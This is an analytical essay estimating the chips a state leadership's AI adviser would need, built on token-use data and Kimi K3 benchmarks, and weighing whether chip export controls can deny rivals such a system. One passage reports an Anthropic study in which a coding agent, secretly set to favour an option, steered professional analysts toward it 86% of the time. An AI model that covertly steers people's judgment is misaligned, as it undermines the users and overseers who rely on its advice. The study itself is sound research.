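# How much computing power an AI adviser to a state's leaders needs, and what chip export controls can do about it

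## The argument and the terms needed to test it

Political leaders have begun to consult AI systems on matters of state. A leadership adviser is an AI system that serves a head of government, ministers and their immediate staff, who may number from dozens to a few thousand people. A state that wants one needs a capable model and the specialised chips to run it. The United States restricts exports of those chips, largely to slow AI development in rival states, above all China. The question is whether these restrictions can still prevent a rival from running a leadership adviser once it has the model.

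The best-documented case of a leader consulting AI is Donald Trump's. Cortellessa (2026), in *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report*, gave an official's account of a meeting in December 2025 at which the president spent hours asking Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, about his presidency and legacy. Foreign policy also came up. The news agency AFP, in The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026), wrote that Trump reportedly asked how Venezuelans might react if American forces captured their president, Nicolás Maduro, and that Grok answered that many would welcome his downfall. American forces seized Maduro weeks later, but AFP added that no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation. The exchange may have changed nothing, since Trump was already ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats, according to a TIME passage quoted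 in Goddard's *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (2026).

Two senior Democrats in Congress, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, wrote to Trump in October 2026 to ask whether he was taking Grok's advice on official business. In their letter (House Judiciary Democrats, 2026), they also wrote that earlier that year the American military was preparing to intercept a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report about parts for a nuclear weapons programme, until officials discovered that the report's author had relied on a chatbot that misidentified the cargo.

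It is hard to measure how much such advice sways a president, but there is some evidence from experts. For *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic asked 50 professional analysts to do a realistic statistical analysis with the company's coding agent, which they had randomly assigned an option to favour. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time. However, choosing a statistical method is very different from deciding to go to war, and a minister also has human advisers who can dispute the AI's advice.

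A leader who consults a company's chatbot sends the questions to that company's computers. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2026), in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, named espionage as a consideration in national-security matters, and Raskin and Garcia asked whether outside companies could access the president's conversations. If the leader's government is foreign to the supplier, the supplier's own government can also cut off its access. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how this happened in June 2026. The US Commerce Department required licences before Anthropic could provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. A government can avoid both problems by running a model on its own machines, but it needs a copy of the model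 to do so.

### Weights, tokens and chips

In practice, a trained AI model is a file of weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that make it up. Anyone with the file and suitable chips can run it without the developer's permission or knowledge.

A model handles text in tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. In inference, the model answers a question by calculating the next token from the question's tokens and its weights, adding that token to the text, and repeating until the answer is complete. Training, the process that produces the weights, takes much more computing than answering a question. The developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions.

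Much of the argument depends on how much more computing it takes to train a model than to run it for a small group of users. Suppose a developer trained a model on 10 trillion tokens, and a leadership of 1,000 people then used it to process a million tokens each per day. At a billion tokens a day, they would take about 27 years to process as many tokens as the training did. They would take about 80 years to match the amount of calculation, because training requires roughly three times as much per token. A million tokens per person may be far too high or far too low. But even if actual use were ten times higher, the leadership would take about eight years to match a calculation that a developer finishes in months.

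Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying and adding large arrays of numbers, which an ordinary processor does slowly. AI chips carry out thousands of these operations at once and have fast memory beside them to hold the weights. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia.

Governments chose to control chips because they are the hardest input to AI to copy. A model's weights fit on a disk drive, and people who know how to train a model take that knowledge with them when they move. Chips are physical objects that somebody has to make, ship and install, and few companies can make the best ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI through its hardware, ranks export controls as the hardware-level enforcement mechanism that governments have implemented most fully. The controls also cover chipmaking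 equipment, notably the lithography machines of the Dutch company ASML. They depend on the supply chain staying concentrated and, according to the survey, are likely to lose leverage if it does not.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips to uranium, which states could control to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. A bomb needs a minimum quantity of fissile material, so a control that keeps a state below that quantity keeps it from having a bomb. AI chips have no single minimum of this kind, because the number needed depends on the task. Training a leading model takes a vast number of chips, but answering one minister's question takes very few, so a control that stops a state from training such a model may be useless for stopping it from running one as an adviser.

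### How a rival gets the weights

A rival can steal a model's weights by breaking into the developer's computers or recruiting someone who works there. It can download the weights of an open-weight model, which is one whose developer has made them public (Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a recent example). Or it can distil a stronger model, which means training its own model on the stronger one's answers. The resulting copy is usually weaker than the original.

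Distillation does not require a break-in. Elbaum (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that an adversary can harvest what it wants from the publicly available models that underpin the Pentagon's systems, rather than from the systems themselves. Unlike theft and downloading, however, distillation requires chips for training.

The quality of an advisory system's advice depends on the model's weights, on the intelligence a state can feed into the model, and on staff who know what to ask and can tell when an answer is wrong.

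### The argument in five steps

The case against chip controls, as far as the adviser is concerned, runs like this:

1. A rival state has the weights of a capable model.
2. The people who need its advice are few.
3. Serving a few people takes few chips.
4. Export controls cannot keep a few chips from a state.
5. Therefore export controls cannot deny that state the adviser.

No known work sets out all five steps. Different authors have argued for individual steps, often for other purposes, and some steps are stronger than others.

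The weak point in the argument is the word "few", which has to mean the same thing in the third and fourth steps. Let N be the smallest number of chips that can hold the adviser's weights in memory and keep up with its work at the busiest hour. Let R be the number of chips the state can get despite the controls and can spare from other uses, whether it bought them earlier, smuggled them in, rents them abroad or makes them at home. Controls deny the state its adviser only if they push R below N. The argument therefore depends on N being no greater than R, which can be true of one state and false of another.

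**The rival has capable weights.** Hendrycks and colleagues make protecting weights a priority for governments, though they are chiefly concerned with theft by rogue actors. Woodward and Rogoyski consider openly released weights, and judge that the gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones on cyber tasks is real but narrowing. Some weights are therefore certainly available, and the dispute is over how good they are and for how long. A model that gives a government an edge this year may be ordinary next year, and a state that stole it has no guarantee of stealing its successor. Testing this premise therefore requires estimating what it takes to adapt the weights and keep the adviser current, which comes after the basic estimate of chips.

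**Few people need the advice.** DiNapoli (2026), in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, argues that a model centred on the Oval Office could reshape presidential decision-making, which would be a large effect from a very small group of users. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discusses an AI that advises a state on strategy. A state's leadership is small, but the number of users does not determine how many tokens they use. A minister who asks for a summary of a cable uses very few. The same minister could ask for two hundred variants of a negotiation, each played out by several AI agents (copies of the model that work through a task on their own), and use more tokens in an afternoon than a department does in a week. The first test of the premise is therefore an estimate of everyday use. A later test adds long reasoning,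 many agents and simulation, and is more likely to weaken the premise.

**Serving few people takes few chips.** Support for this comes from work on quite different problems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a study of how states could check one another's compliance with a treaty, notes that inference typically requires less computing power than training. Woodward and Rogoyski write that small and middle powers could control inference but could not train frontier models at the leaders' pace. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) observes that people already run open-weight models on consumer hardware with free software. These models are quantized, meaning that their weights have been rounded to take up less memory, and a model that runs on a desktop computer may be too slow or perform too poorly for a cabinet office. None of these sources gives the number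 of chips needed, which has to be calculated for a particular model, workload and chip after estimating use.

The sources disagree most on the premise that **controls cannot stop a few chips**. The treaty study considered a scheme in which an authority would restrict which chips can run a given model. If the model needed more than 64 cutting-edge chips, the scheme "may be feasible but would be very difficult"; if consumer hardware could run it, controlling all such hardware would probably be infeasible. This is the closest the sources come to stating the premise directly, but it concerns restrictions built into chips under an international agreement rather than export licences. According to the same passage, restrictions on data-centre chips could still be effective if consumer hardware can run the model only very slowly.

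The export controls have a mixed record. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an assessment by the researcher Haydn Belfield that they have been "mostly successful" in curbing the spread of the most advanced chips, and also reports documented cases of chips reaching restricted buyers through third countries. A control that stops most of a large flow of chips succeeds if its aim is to prevent the training of a rival frontier model, but the chips that get through may still be ample for an adviser.

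Hendrycks and colleagues are more hopeful about keeping chips from terrorist groups and small pariah states. They propose tracking shipments and inventories more closely and building geolocation features into the chips. If that worked, the fourth step would fail first for the weakest states, which also have the least computing power to fall back on. *The Open-Weight Paradox* reports a classification of countries into a "Compute North" with chips for training, a "Compute South" with chips for inference, and a "Compute Desert" with no GPUs available. China, at the other extreme, has its own chip industry. Testing the premise requires counting the chips each kind of state can get and checking whether the export rules cover a system this small.

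**Controls cannot deny a state the adviser.** Even if all four premises hold, export controls might still limit what else a rival can do with the model. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state's power to depend both on how capable its AI systems are and on how many chips it has to run them. A rival with excellent model weights and a few dozen chips could use the model to advise its cabinet, but for little else. With a million chips, it could run the same model across its economy and armed forces. In a later essay, Amodei lists chip export controls and transparency legislation among measures that "are not enough" for the risks ahead, a view that is compatible with keeping the controls. Their remaining value once a rival has the weights has to be weighed separately, after estimating how many chips the adviser needs.

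## Estimating how much a leadership adviser would be used

The number of chips an adviser needs depends on how many tokens it must read and write in its busiest hour. The tokens it writes, called output tokens, are easier to estimate. They include reasoning and discarded drafts that the user never sees. The average output rate in tokens per second is the number of users multiplied by the output tokens each one uses in a day, divided by the 86,400 seconds in a day.

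That average is too low to plan with. It spreads requests over 24 hours, though most arrive within about eight. It also leaves out the text the model reads before answering and the work it does overnight while nobody is waiting. The table multiplies the average by four to account for the busy hours, but it doesn't correct for the other two omissions. Its three cases are the author's calculations, not measurements of any real government.

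| Case | Users | Output tokens per person per day | Output tokens per day | Average per second | Busiest hour, per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50 | 100,000 | 5 million | about 60 | about 230 |
| Middle | 200 | 5 million | 1 billion | about 11,600 | about 46,000 |
| Large | 2,000 | 5 million | 10 billion | about 116,000 | about 463,000 |

In the small case, a head of government and a private office use the adviser as a chatbot. A person could read at most about 100,000 tokens in a working day. That is about 75,000 words, which would take five hours to read at 250 words a minute.

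Five million tokens would take 250 hours to read, so if one person uses that many in a day, nearly all of them must be text that agents write for themselves or one another: plans, notes on documents, drafts, and checks of drafts. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), a study of the world's capacity for inference, puts the slowest speed that users find acceptable at roughly 35 tokens a second. At that speed, one agent writes about 3 million tokens in 24 hours, so using 5 million a day means having more than one agent writing around the clock, on average. The middle case assumes this level of use for a cabinet and its closest staff, and the large case extends it to everyone in the offices around them.

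### How much one person uses

The figure of 5 million output tokens a day comes from Epoch AI, which cited reports that some Apple software engineers may spend up to 300 dollars a day on tokens. Epoch AI converted that spending to tokens at the prices of Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model. It assumed that the model reads 25 tokens for every token it writes, and that 80% of the input is cached, meaning that the system has read it recently and kept the results. Each million output tokens then comes with 5 million tokens of fresh input and 20 million of cached input. At 25 dollars per million tokens for output, 5 dollars for fresh input and 50 cents for cached input, the total is 25 + 25 + 10 = 60 dollars, so 300 dollars buys 5 million output tokens.

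The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Without caching, the same money buys only 2 million. It buys about 2.5 million at the prices of the newer Claude Fable 5, which are double those used here, according to TechRadar's *Tokenmaxxing* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that it buys 25 million with the cheaper open-weight model Kimi K2.6.

It is also unclear who gets the 300 dollars. Saleem, in *Apple Is Now Penalizing Its Internal Teams That Don’t Use Enough AI*, reported the same sum as an anecdote about the business staff in Apple's global sourcing teams, but the wording does not make clear whether each person or each team gets it. If business staff each get that sum, the figure is more relevant to a government than one for programmers would be. But an allowance does not measure use, and Saleem also reported that Apple is more likely to refuse replacement staff to teams that fall far short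 of their budget, which gives them a reason to use tokens they don't need.

Meta's figure is a count of actual tokens. Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, reported that an employee's leaderboard of AI use showed more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days for a company of over 85,000 people. That is about 23.5 million tokens per employee per day, counting both input and output. At 25 input tokens per output token, slightly under a million of these were output, which Epoch AI rounds to a million. The leaderboard inflated the total because some employees left agents running for hours to climb it. Huang, Brookhart and Patel (2026), in *TokenBudgeting*, attributed this to poor incentives and found nothing similar at the other companies they spoke to.

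Spending records cover many more firms. *The most AI-obsessed companies spend $7,500 per employee per month* (Dina, 2026) reports data from Ramp, which handles business expenses. *Salesforce Memo Sets AI Token Budgets of $100 to $1,000* (Business of GTM, 2026) gives the monthly limits Salesforce set for its sales and service staff. Huang and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure for average spending by developers who use its coding agent, Claude Code, and the cap Uber imposed after spending its annual AI budget in four months. The table converts these sums into tokens at the same 60 dollars per million output tokens, assuming 21 working days a month.

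| Monthly spending per person | Rough output tokens per working day |
|---|---|
| Median firm in Ramp's data: $11 | 9,000 |
| Salesforce budgets: $100 to $1,000 | 80,000 to 800,000 |
| Average Claude Code developer: $150 to $250 | 120,000 to 200,000 |
| Uber's cap: $1,500 | 1.2 million |
| Top 1% of firms in Ramp's data: $7,500 | 6 million |

A hundred thousand tokens a day looks about right for someone who uses AI regularly but not intensively. Five million is far above what most organisations average. Even the top firms in Ramp's data may not reach it through their own staff, because the heaviest spenders include AI companies that build products on other companies' models, and part of their spending probably serves customers.

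The figure is still sensible for a leadership. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large-scale inference demand* suggests that some current agents use between the low millions and the low tens of millions of tokens to do a day of an analyst's or programmer's work. If that range includes input, and an analyst's day takes 10 million tokens, a person whose agents write 5 million tokens and read 125 million a day would have the equivalent of about 13 extra analysts. Many ministers already have more staff than that. The essay adds that work requiring more judgement might take tens or hundreds of millions of tokens a day, in which case the same allowance might amount to one or two analysts.

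A high figure also makes the test stricter, because a rival that can get enough chips to serve 200 people at 5 million tokens each can also serve them at Meta's lower average.

### Long inputs

Most of the text that a model handles is input, so an estimate based only on its answers leaves out most of the workload. Epoch AI uses three sizes of request, each producing 1,000 tokens of output: 8,000 tokens of input for general use, 25,000 for typical work by coding agents, and 128,000 for long sessions. In the middle usage case, where the adviser produces a billion output tokens a day, it would also process 8 billion, 25 billion or 128 billion input tokens daily, depending on the size of request.

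A leadership's requests are likely to be long. A question about a treaty may come with the treaty, earlier drafts, the negotiating record and several intelligence assessments, which together could exceed 128,000 tokens, or about 96,000 words. Agents lengthen the input further, because an agent that takes fifty steps calls the model at least fifty times, and each call normally includes the instructions and most of what has happened so far.

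Caching saves much of this work because the model does not have to process repeated text again. eWeek's *AI Agents Use 5 Times More LLM Tokens Than Humans* reports an analysis by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in which cached input made up about 85% of use, close to Epoch AI's 80%. With 80% cached, the model has to process only 5 billion of the middle case's 25 billion input tokens. However, the saved results take up memory, and the chips have to read them again for every token the model writes. Epoch AI estimates that the same chips produce about 40 times as many output tokens per second with the shortest inputs as with the longest. An error in the assumed input length can therefore matter as much as an error in the number of users.

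### Busy hours and overnight work

The factor of four corresponds to a working day in which people make all their requests within eight hours. The average rate during those hours is then three times the 24-hour average. If the busiest hour is a third busier than the working-day average, its rate is four times the 24-hour average. A crisis in which every minister asks questions at once would push the peak rate higher.

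Commercial suppliers can smooth out such peaks. Their customers live in different time zones, and Epoch AI notes that Anthropic has cut quotas at peak hours and rewarded customers for working at other times. A government has fewer ways to do this for a leadership adviser, which handles secrets and so probably cannot send its overflow to a public cloud. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that secret and top-secret work has to run on separate systems that only the department can use, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). A government can make junior staff wait in a crisis, but otherwise it has to own enough chips for its busiest hour.

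Those chips then stand idle for much of the day. A system that can write 46,000 tokens a second could write 4 billion in 24 hours, but in the middle case people use only 1 billion. Work that can wait until night, such as preparing the morning's briefings, could use up to 3 billion more tokens without extra chips, if its inputs are no longer than daytime inputs.

For a small leadership, the adviser can generate more tokens in unattended work than in answering people's requests. Suppose it scans 200,000 news items, cables and intercepts a day and writes a 100-token note on each, for 20 million output tokens. It also prepares 50 briefings overnight, writing 200,000 tokens for each, which adds another 10 million. The total of 30 million is six times what the 50 people in the small case use. Spread evenly over the day, it comes to about 350 tokens a second, more than the 230 they need at their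 busiest. In the middle case, the same jobs would add only 3%.

### A check against the Pentagon

The closest thing to a public record of AI use across a whole ministry comes from GenAI.mil, the platform that has given Pentagon staff access to commercial AI models since December 9, 2025. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reported 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts by late May. That is about four prompts a second on average over five and a half months. If answers averaged 1,000 tokens, as in Epoch AI's general case, the platform generated about 4,000 tokens a second, roughly a third of the middle case's average.

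So 200 heavy users of agents could need more output than 1.3 million Pentagon staff got from their prompts. The number of users is therefore a poor guide to workload. The Pentagon's users sent about 44 prompts each over the whole period, while at 1,000 tokens per answer, even the small case's 100,000 tokens a day would take 100 prompts a day. The time people spend using AI is not a much better guide. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* gives an average of 17 minutes a day for ChatGPT users, but notes that a model may process more tokens in the same number of sessions, for instance by reasoning at greater length.

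User numbers have kept rising. The platform passed one million users within two months of its launch, according to the War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* (2026). Michael gave a figure of 1.5 million in June, and *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported 1.7 million at the end of August. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) quoted a senior official who repeated the 1.7 million in late September and said that about 500,000 of those users seemed to use AI nearly every day. A day later, Graham (2026) appeared under the headline *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, which is higher than the running total of 1.7 million. Either the 1.7 million was out of date or the two officials were counting different things.

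Harper's report of half a million near-daily users is easier to believe than Michael's claim in June that one and a half million people were using AI every day. If the 1.3 million users in May had each sent just one prompt a day, they would have reached 57 million prompts in 44 days.

Prompt counts also leave out, or badly understate, the heaviest work. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) reported that staff had built over 103,000 agents by mid-April and were running about 180,000 agent sessions a week, where a session means one person using one agent once. The Pentagon has not said how long these sessions are. If an average session wrote 1,000 tokens, all of them together would add about 300 tokens a second. If it wrote 100,000, they would add about 30,000, over seven times the estimate for prompts. (Even the number of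 sessions is uncertain: Breaking Defense put the total at more than 1.1 million in April, while CDO Magazine gave more than 870,000 in May.)

Uploaded documents also greatly increase the number of input tokens. A prompt of one or two sentences is about 30 tokens, according to an OpenAI estimate that Munis quotes, so 57 million such prompts would total 1.7 billion tokens. Staff also uploaded 6.9 million documents. At 10,000 tokens each, or perhaps 15 pages, these would total 69 billion tokens, 40 times as many as the prompts. One of Michael's examples was an official who loads all the papers on a subject and asks for a draft report to Congress, which may count as one prompt, just as a request to reword an email does.

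One also can't estimate a cabinet's use by scaling down the Pentagon's average. Jacob Glassman, a Pentagon science official, pointed out in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) that many of the department's staff are mechanics and don't sit at a computer all day. Almost everyone in a leader's office does, and most of their work is reading and drafting documents.

### Why today's use is not a ceiling

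Use has grown too fast for any current figure to serve as an upper limit. TechRadar's *Today, the token economy is emerging* (2026) cites official Chinese statistics that put the whole country's use at 100 billion tokens a day at the start of 2024, and gives a figure of about 140 trillion a day for March 2026. The large case, with 10 billion tokens of output and 250 billion of input a day, would have exceeded all of China's use at the start of 2024 but made up less than 0.2% of it in March 2026.

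Epoch AI's indicators suggest that worldwide demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year. If use per person grew that fast, someone using 100,000 output tokens a day would pass 5 million in about 20 months. Individual use has probably grown more slowly, since part of the increase comes from new users. The caps that Huang and colleagues describe also show that employers limit use when it gets expensive. But a state that runs its own model doesn't pay per token, so once it has bought the chips and electricity, its leaders can use the model all day at little extra cost.

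The heaviest users far exceed the middle case's 5 million output tokens per person per day. Munis reported that the heaviest user at OpenAI used 210 billion tokens in one week in March 2026. With 25 input tokens for each output token, that is more than a billion output tokens a day, which is more than the middle case's total for all 200 people. A leadership that set agents to search through thousands of possible strategies could use as many.

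## Converting the workload into chips

N, the number of chips an adviser needs, depends on how much memory its weights take up and on the workload of its busiest hour. Memory usually determines N for a small leadership, and workload determines it for a large one.

The example here is Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot AI published in July 2026. Its dimensions are public, and several groups have measured how fast it runs on different chips.

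### Fitting the weights into memory

A chip can calculate quickly only with numbers stored in its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory stacked beside the processor. Together, the adviser's chips must therefore have enough HBM to hold all the model's weights and the working data for each request in progress.

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which is another word for weights. According to its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the weights are 4-bit numbers, which take up half a byte each. That would come to 1.4 terabytes. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the size of the actual file as 1.56 terabytes. It is larger partly because some components, including the attention layers, keep more precise numbers, as SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* explains. (SemiAnalysis is a research firm that tracks the chip industry.)

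An Nvidia B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has 2.3 terabytes, enough to hold K3. Eight of the older B200s, at about 186 gigabytes each, fall just short. *Kimi K3 Is Here*, a guide from the developers of vLLM, a free program for running models, gives the minimum as 8 B300s or 16 B200s. Eight of AMD's MI355X chips are also enough. The same developers' setup instructions, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, recommend more than one server for production traffic and link to a version for Huawei's chips.

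The notes on requests in progress, called the KV cache, are the saved results that make caching possible. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), which describes a rival to vLLM, puts their size at about 27 kilobytes per token, plus a fixed 54 megabytes per request on each of eight chips. In the simplest arrangement every chip keeps its own copy of the notes, so a 128,000-token dossier takes about 3.5 gigabytes on each. If the program may use 90% of the memory, as in vLLM's example, each B300 has about 64 gigabytes left after loading its share of the weights, and the server can hold at most 18 such dossiers at once. Splitting the notes between the chips, which LMSYS also describes, would raise that to about 130. Either is enough for a private office of 50 people, who will rarely have 18 long dossiers open in the same second.

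SemiAnalysis reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators. The weights fill two thirds of the memory on eight B300s but could fill less than a tenth on 64, which leaves far more room to process requests at the same time. That matters a great deal to a company that sells tokens to the public and wants each one to be cheap, but a government that only wants answers can ignore the advice.

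### Reading, writing and sharing the weights

Inference has two stages that use the chips differently. In prefill, the model reads the whole input at once. Each weight the chips fetch from memory is used for thousands of tokens, so the limit is how fast the chips can calculate. In decode, the model writes one token at a time, and the chips must fetch the weights again for each one, so they spend most of their time waiting for memory.

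The remedy is to batch requests. If a hundred people are waiting for answers, the chips fetch the weights once and use them to write the next token of all hundred answers. Each person still waits roughly as long for a token, but the system writes nearly a hundred times as many tokens in that time.

Epoch AI turned this into a formula for a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, an earlier and smaller Moonshot model than K3. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of their many parts, called experts. K2.6 has a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active, meaning used, for each token. K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, which makes 104 billion parameters active. Each active parameter requires two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition. Epoch assumes that the time needed is either the time spent calculating or the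 time spent moving data, whichever is longer, because the chips can do both at once.

Take a batch of B requests, each with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The calculating takes 1.5 milliseconds per request: 1 for reading and 0.5 for writing. As for moving data, K2.6's weights occupy 500 gigabytes and the rack can move 576 terabytes a second, so one pass through the weights takes 0.87 milliseconds. A thousand output tokens need a thousand passes, or about 869 milliseconds, however many requests share them. Each request then adds half a millisecond for fetching its own notes. The time for the whole batch is therefore

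max(1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B) milliseconds.

With 10 requests, the batch takes 874 milliseconds and the rack writes about 11,000 tokens a second. With 100 it takes 919 milliseconds and writes 109,000. At about 869 requests the two sides of the formula are equal, the rack writes some 670,000 tokens a second, and adding more requests no longer helps. (A very small batch does slightly better than this, because the chips can skip experts that no request needs.)

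With speculative decoding, a large model can produce several tokens per pass. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once. Epoch AI estimates that this triples writing speed at a given batch size, but raises total output by a factor of only 1.6 to 2 because it doesn't speed up reading.

Real systems run much slower than the formula predicts because chips wait for one another, software adds delays, and data has to travel between processors. Epoch AI compared its predictions with 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same core design as K2.6, and found the predictions five times too high on average. It then adjusted the formula to fit the measurements, so that chips achieve 65% of their rated calculating speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, and every token takes an extra 5 milliseconds. The adjusted formula gives about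 400,000 output tokens a second per rack, or 5,600 per chip.

That figure goes beyond what anyone had measured, since the largest test run used much less than a full rack. The original formula was more accurate for large, busy systems than for small ones, which is somewhat reassuring, but a twofold error wouldn't be surprising.

### Why long inputs cost so much

All of this assumes inputs of 8,000 tokens, but a state leadership's inputs are likely to be longer. Epoch AI estimates that all the GB200 and GB300 chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 could together generate 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000-token inputs, 6 billion with 25,000-token inputs, and 500 million with 128,000-token inputs. Making the input 16 times longer therefore cuts output by a factor of 40.

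The rest of the fall comes from attention, the part of the model that compares each token with all the tokens before it. Twice the text means twice as many tokens, each with twice as many others to compare, so the work quadruples. Redoing the calculation for K2.6 with Epoch AI's method gives roughly these times for a full rack, before the adjustment for real systems:

| Work per request | 8,000-token input | 128,000-token input |
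|---|---|---|
| Reading: arithmetic with the weights | 0.7 ms | 11 ms |
| Reading: attention | 0.2 ms | 46 ms |
| Writing 1,000 tokens | 0.3 to 0.5 ms | 3 ms |
| Total | 1.2 to 1.5 ms | 60 ms |

Computation with the weights grows sixteenfold, but attention grows 256-fold, from a small share of the total to most of it. Total computation therefore grows by a factor of between forty and fifty. Epoch AI's totals are rounded, so the figure of forty is also approximate.

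The calculation also leaves out caching, so it overstates the cost of asking several questions about the same document.

### Chips for the three cases

Applying the same falls in throughput to a single rack running K2.6 gives about 400,000 tokens a second for the shortest inputs, 120,000 for the middle length and 10,000 for the longest. K3 has 3.25 times as many active parameters, so the simplest adjustment is to divide these figures by 3.25.

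In the middle case, 200 people need 46,000 tokens a second in the busiest hour. With 25,000-token inputs, a rack running K3 writes about 37,000 a second, so they need one and a quarter racks, or 90 chips. The table shows the result of the same calculation for each case, or the minimum number of chips that K3 fits on if that is larger.

| Case | Tokens per second, busiest hour | Chips, 8,000-token inputs | Chips, 25,000-token inputs | Chips, 128,000-token inputs |
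|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (50 people) | 230 | 8 to 16 | 8 to 16 | 8 to 16 |
| Middle (200 people) | 46,000 | 30 | 90 | 1,100 |
| Large (2,000 people) | 463,000 | 270 | 900 | 11,000 |

The plausible range therefore runs from one eight-chip server to roughly a thousand GPUs. The 11,000 in the corner is implausible for advice alone, because it assumes that the agents of 2,000 people read 1.3 trillion tokens a day, nearly 1% of China's total use in March 2026, and never reuse any of them.

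Dividing by 3.25 also overstates how many chips K3 needs when inputs are long. In 69 of its 93 layers, K3 uses a form of attention that stores a fixed-size summary instead of data on every token, so the computation per token doesn't rise with length. Only the other 24 layers compare each token with all the earlier ones. Repeating the calculation with K3's own dimensions gives about 66 milliseconds for a long request, compared with 60 for K2.6. On that basis, the middle case with long inputs needs about 370 chips rather than 1,100.

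Newer models may need even fewer chips. Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro, a successor to K3, in November 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more training, so it should need about as much memory. But according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Moonshot changed the 24 resource-intensive layers so that each token attends to at most 2,048 selected earlier positions instead of all of them. A calculation based on K2.6 therefore overstates what such a model needs for a long dossier.

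Measurements of K3 itself provide a check. AgentX, a test in SemiAnalysis' public InferenceX benchmark, replays recorded sessions of coding agents. The median input is 140,000 tokens long, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison* reports that on racks of 72 linked GB300 chips, K3 handled 11,814 tokens a second per chip while writing to each user at 107 tokens a second.

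That number is much higher than Epoch AI's because it counts input as well as output, and most of the input comes from the cache. If there are 128 input tokens for each output token, 11,814 tokens a second includes only about 92 output tokens. The middle case would then need around 500 chips, which falls between the two calculated figures of 370 and 1,100. This agreement shouldn't inspire too much confidence, though, because the AgentX system could in principle take 99% of the input in a typical request from the cache, whereas Epoch AI's formula allows for no caching. A leadership that feeds its adviser fresh intelligence all day would fall somewhere in between.

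### Few users, wasted chips

A small leadership uses its chips very inefficiently because it has too few users to fill a batch. vLLM measured 111 tokens a second for a single K3 user on eight GB300 chips without speculative decoding, or about 14 per chip. Epoch AI's formula implies about 1,700 per chip for K3 with short inputs and a full batch.

It makes little difference to the number of chips, however. The private office needs eight because K3 won't fit on fewer, and it gets their whole capacity even if it doesn't use it all. Even handling one request at a time, at 111 tokens a second, the server could write 9.6 million tokens in 24 hours, nearly twice what the 50 people in the small case use. (That ignores reading time, but eight B300s should read even a 128,000-token dossier in about a second.) In the busiest hour the office needs 230 tokens a second, or about five simultaneous requests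 at 50 tokens a second each. The five requests share the same passes through the weights, so each pass takes almost no longer than it would for one request.

Larger leaderships don't have this problem, because a batch is made up of requests, and one person's agents can send several at once. In the middle case, 46,000 tokens a second at 35 tokens a second per agent means about 1,300 agents writing at once, or six or seven for each of the 200 people. That is more than enough to fill the batches in Epoch AI's formula.

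Demand for faster responses can increase the number of chips needed. To write faster for each user, the system has to use smaller batches, so each chip does less work overall. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* gives the trade-off for B300 servers on AgentX. The last column below converts its measurements into chips for the middle case, again assuming 128 input tokens for each output token.

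| Speed for each user, tokens per second | Input and output tokens per second per chip | Chips for the middle case |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7,855 | 760 |
| 50 | 6,083 | 980 |
| 75 | 4,650 | 1,300 |
| 100 | 4,051 | 1,500 |
| 150 | 2,075 | 2,900 |
| 200 | 2,027 | 2,900 |

Raising the speed from 30 to 200 tokens a second nearly quadruples the number of chips needed. The increase can be much larger. In another configuration that SemiAnalysis describes, raising the speed for each user from 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each chip's output to about a thirtieth.

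This affects the small case too. At 100 tokens a second per user, eight B300s would generate about 250 tokens a second in total with long inputs, just above the 230 that the office needs. At 150 tokens a second per user, they would generate only about 130 in total, and the office would have to buy a second server.

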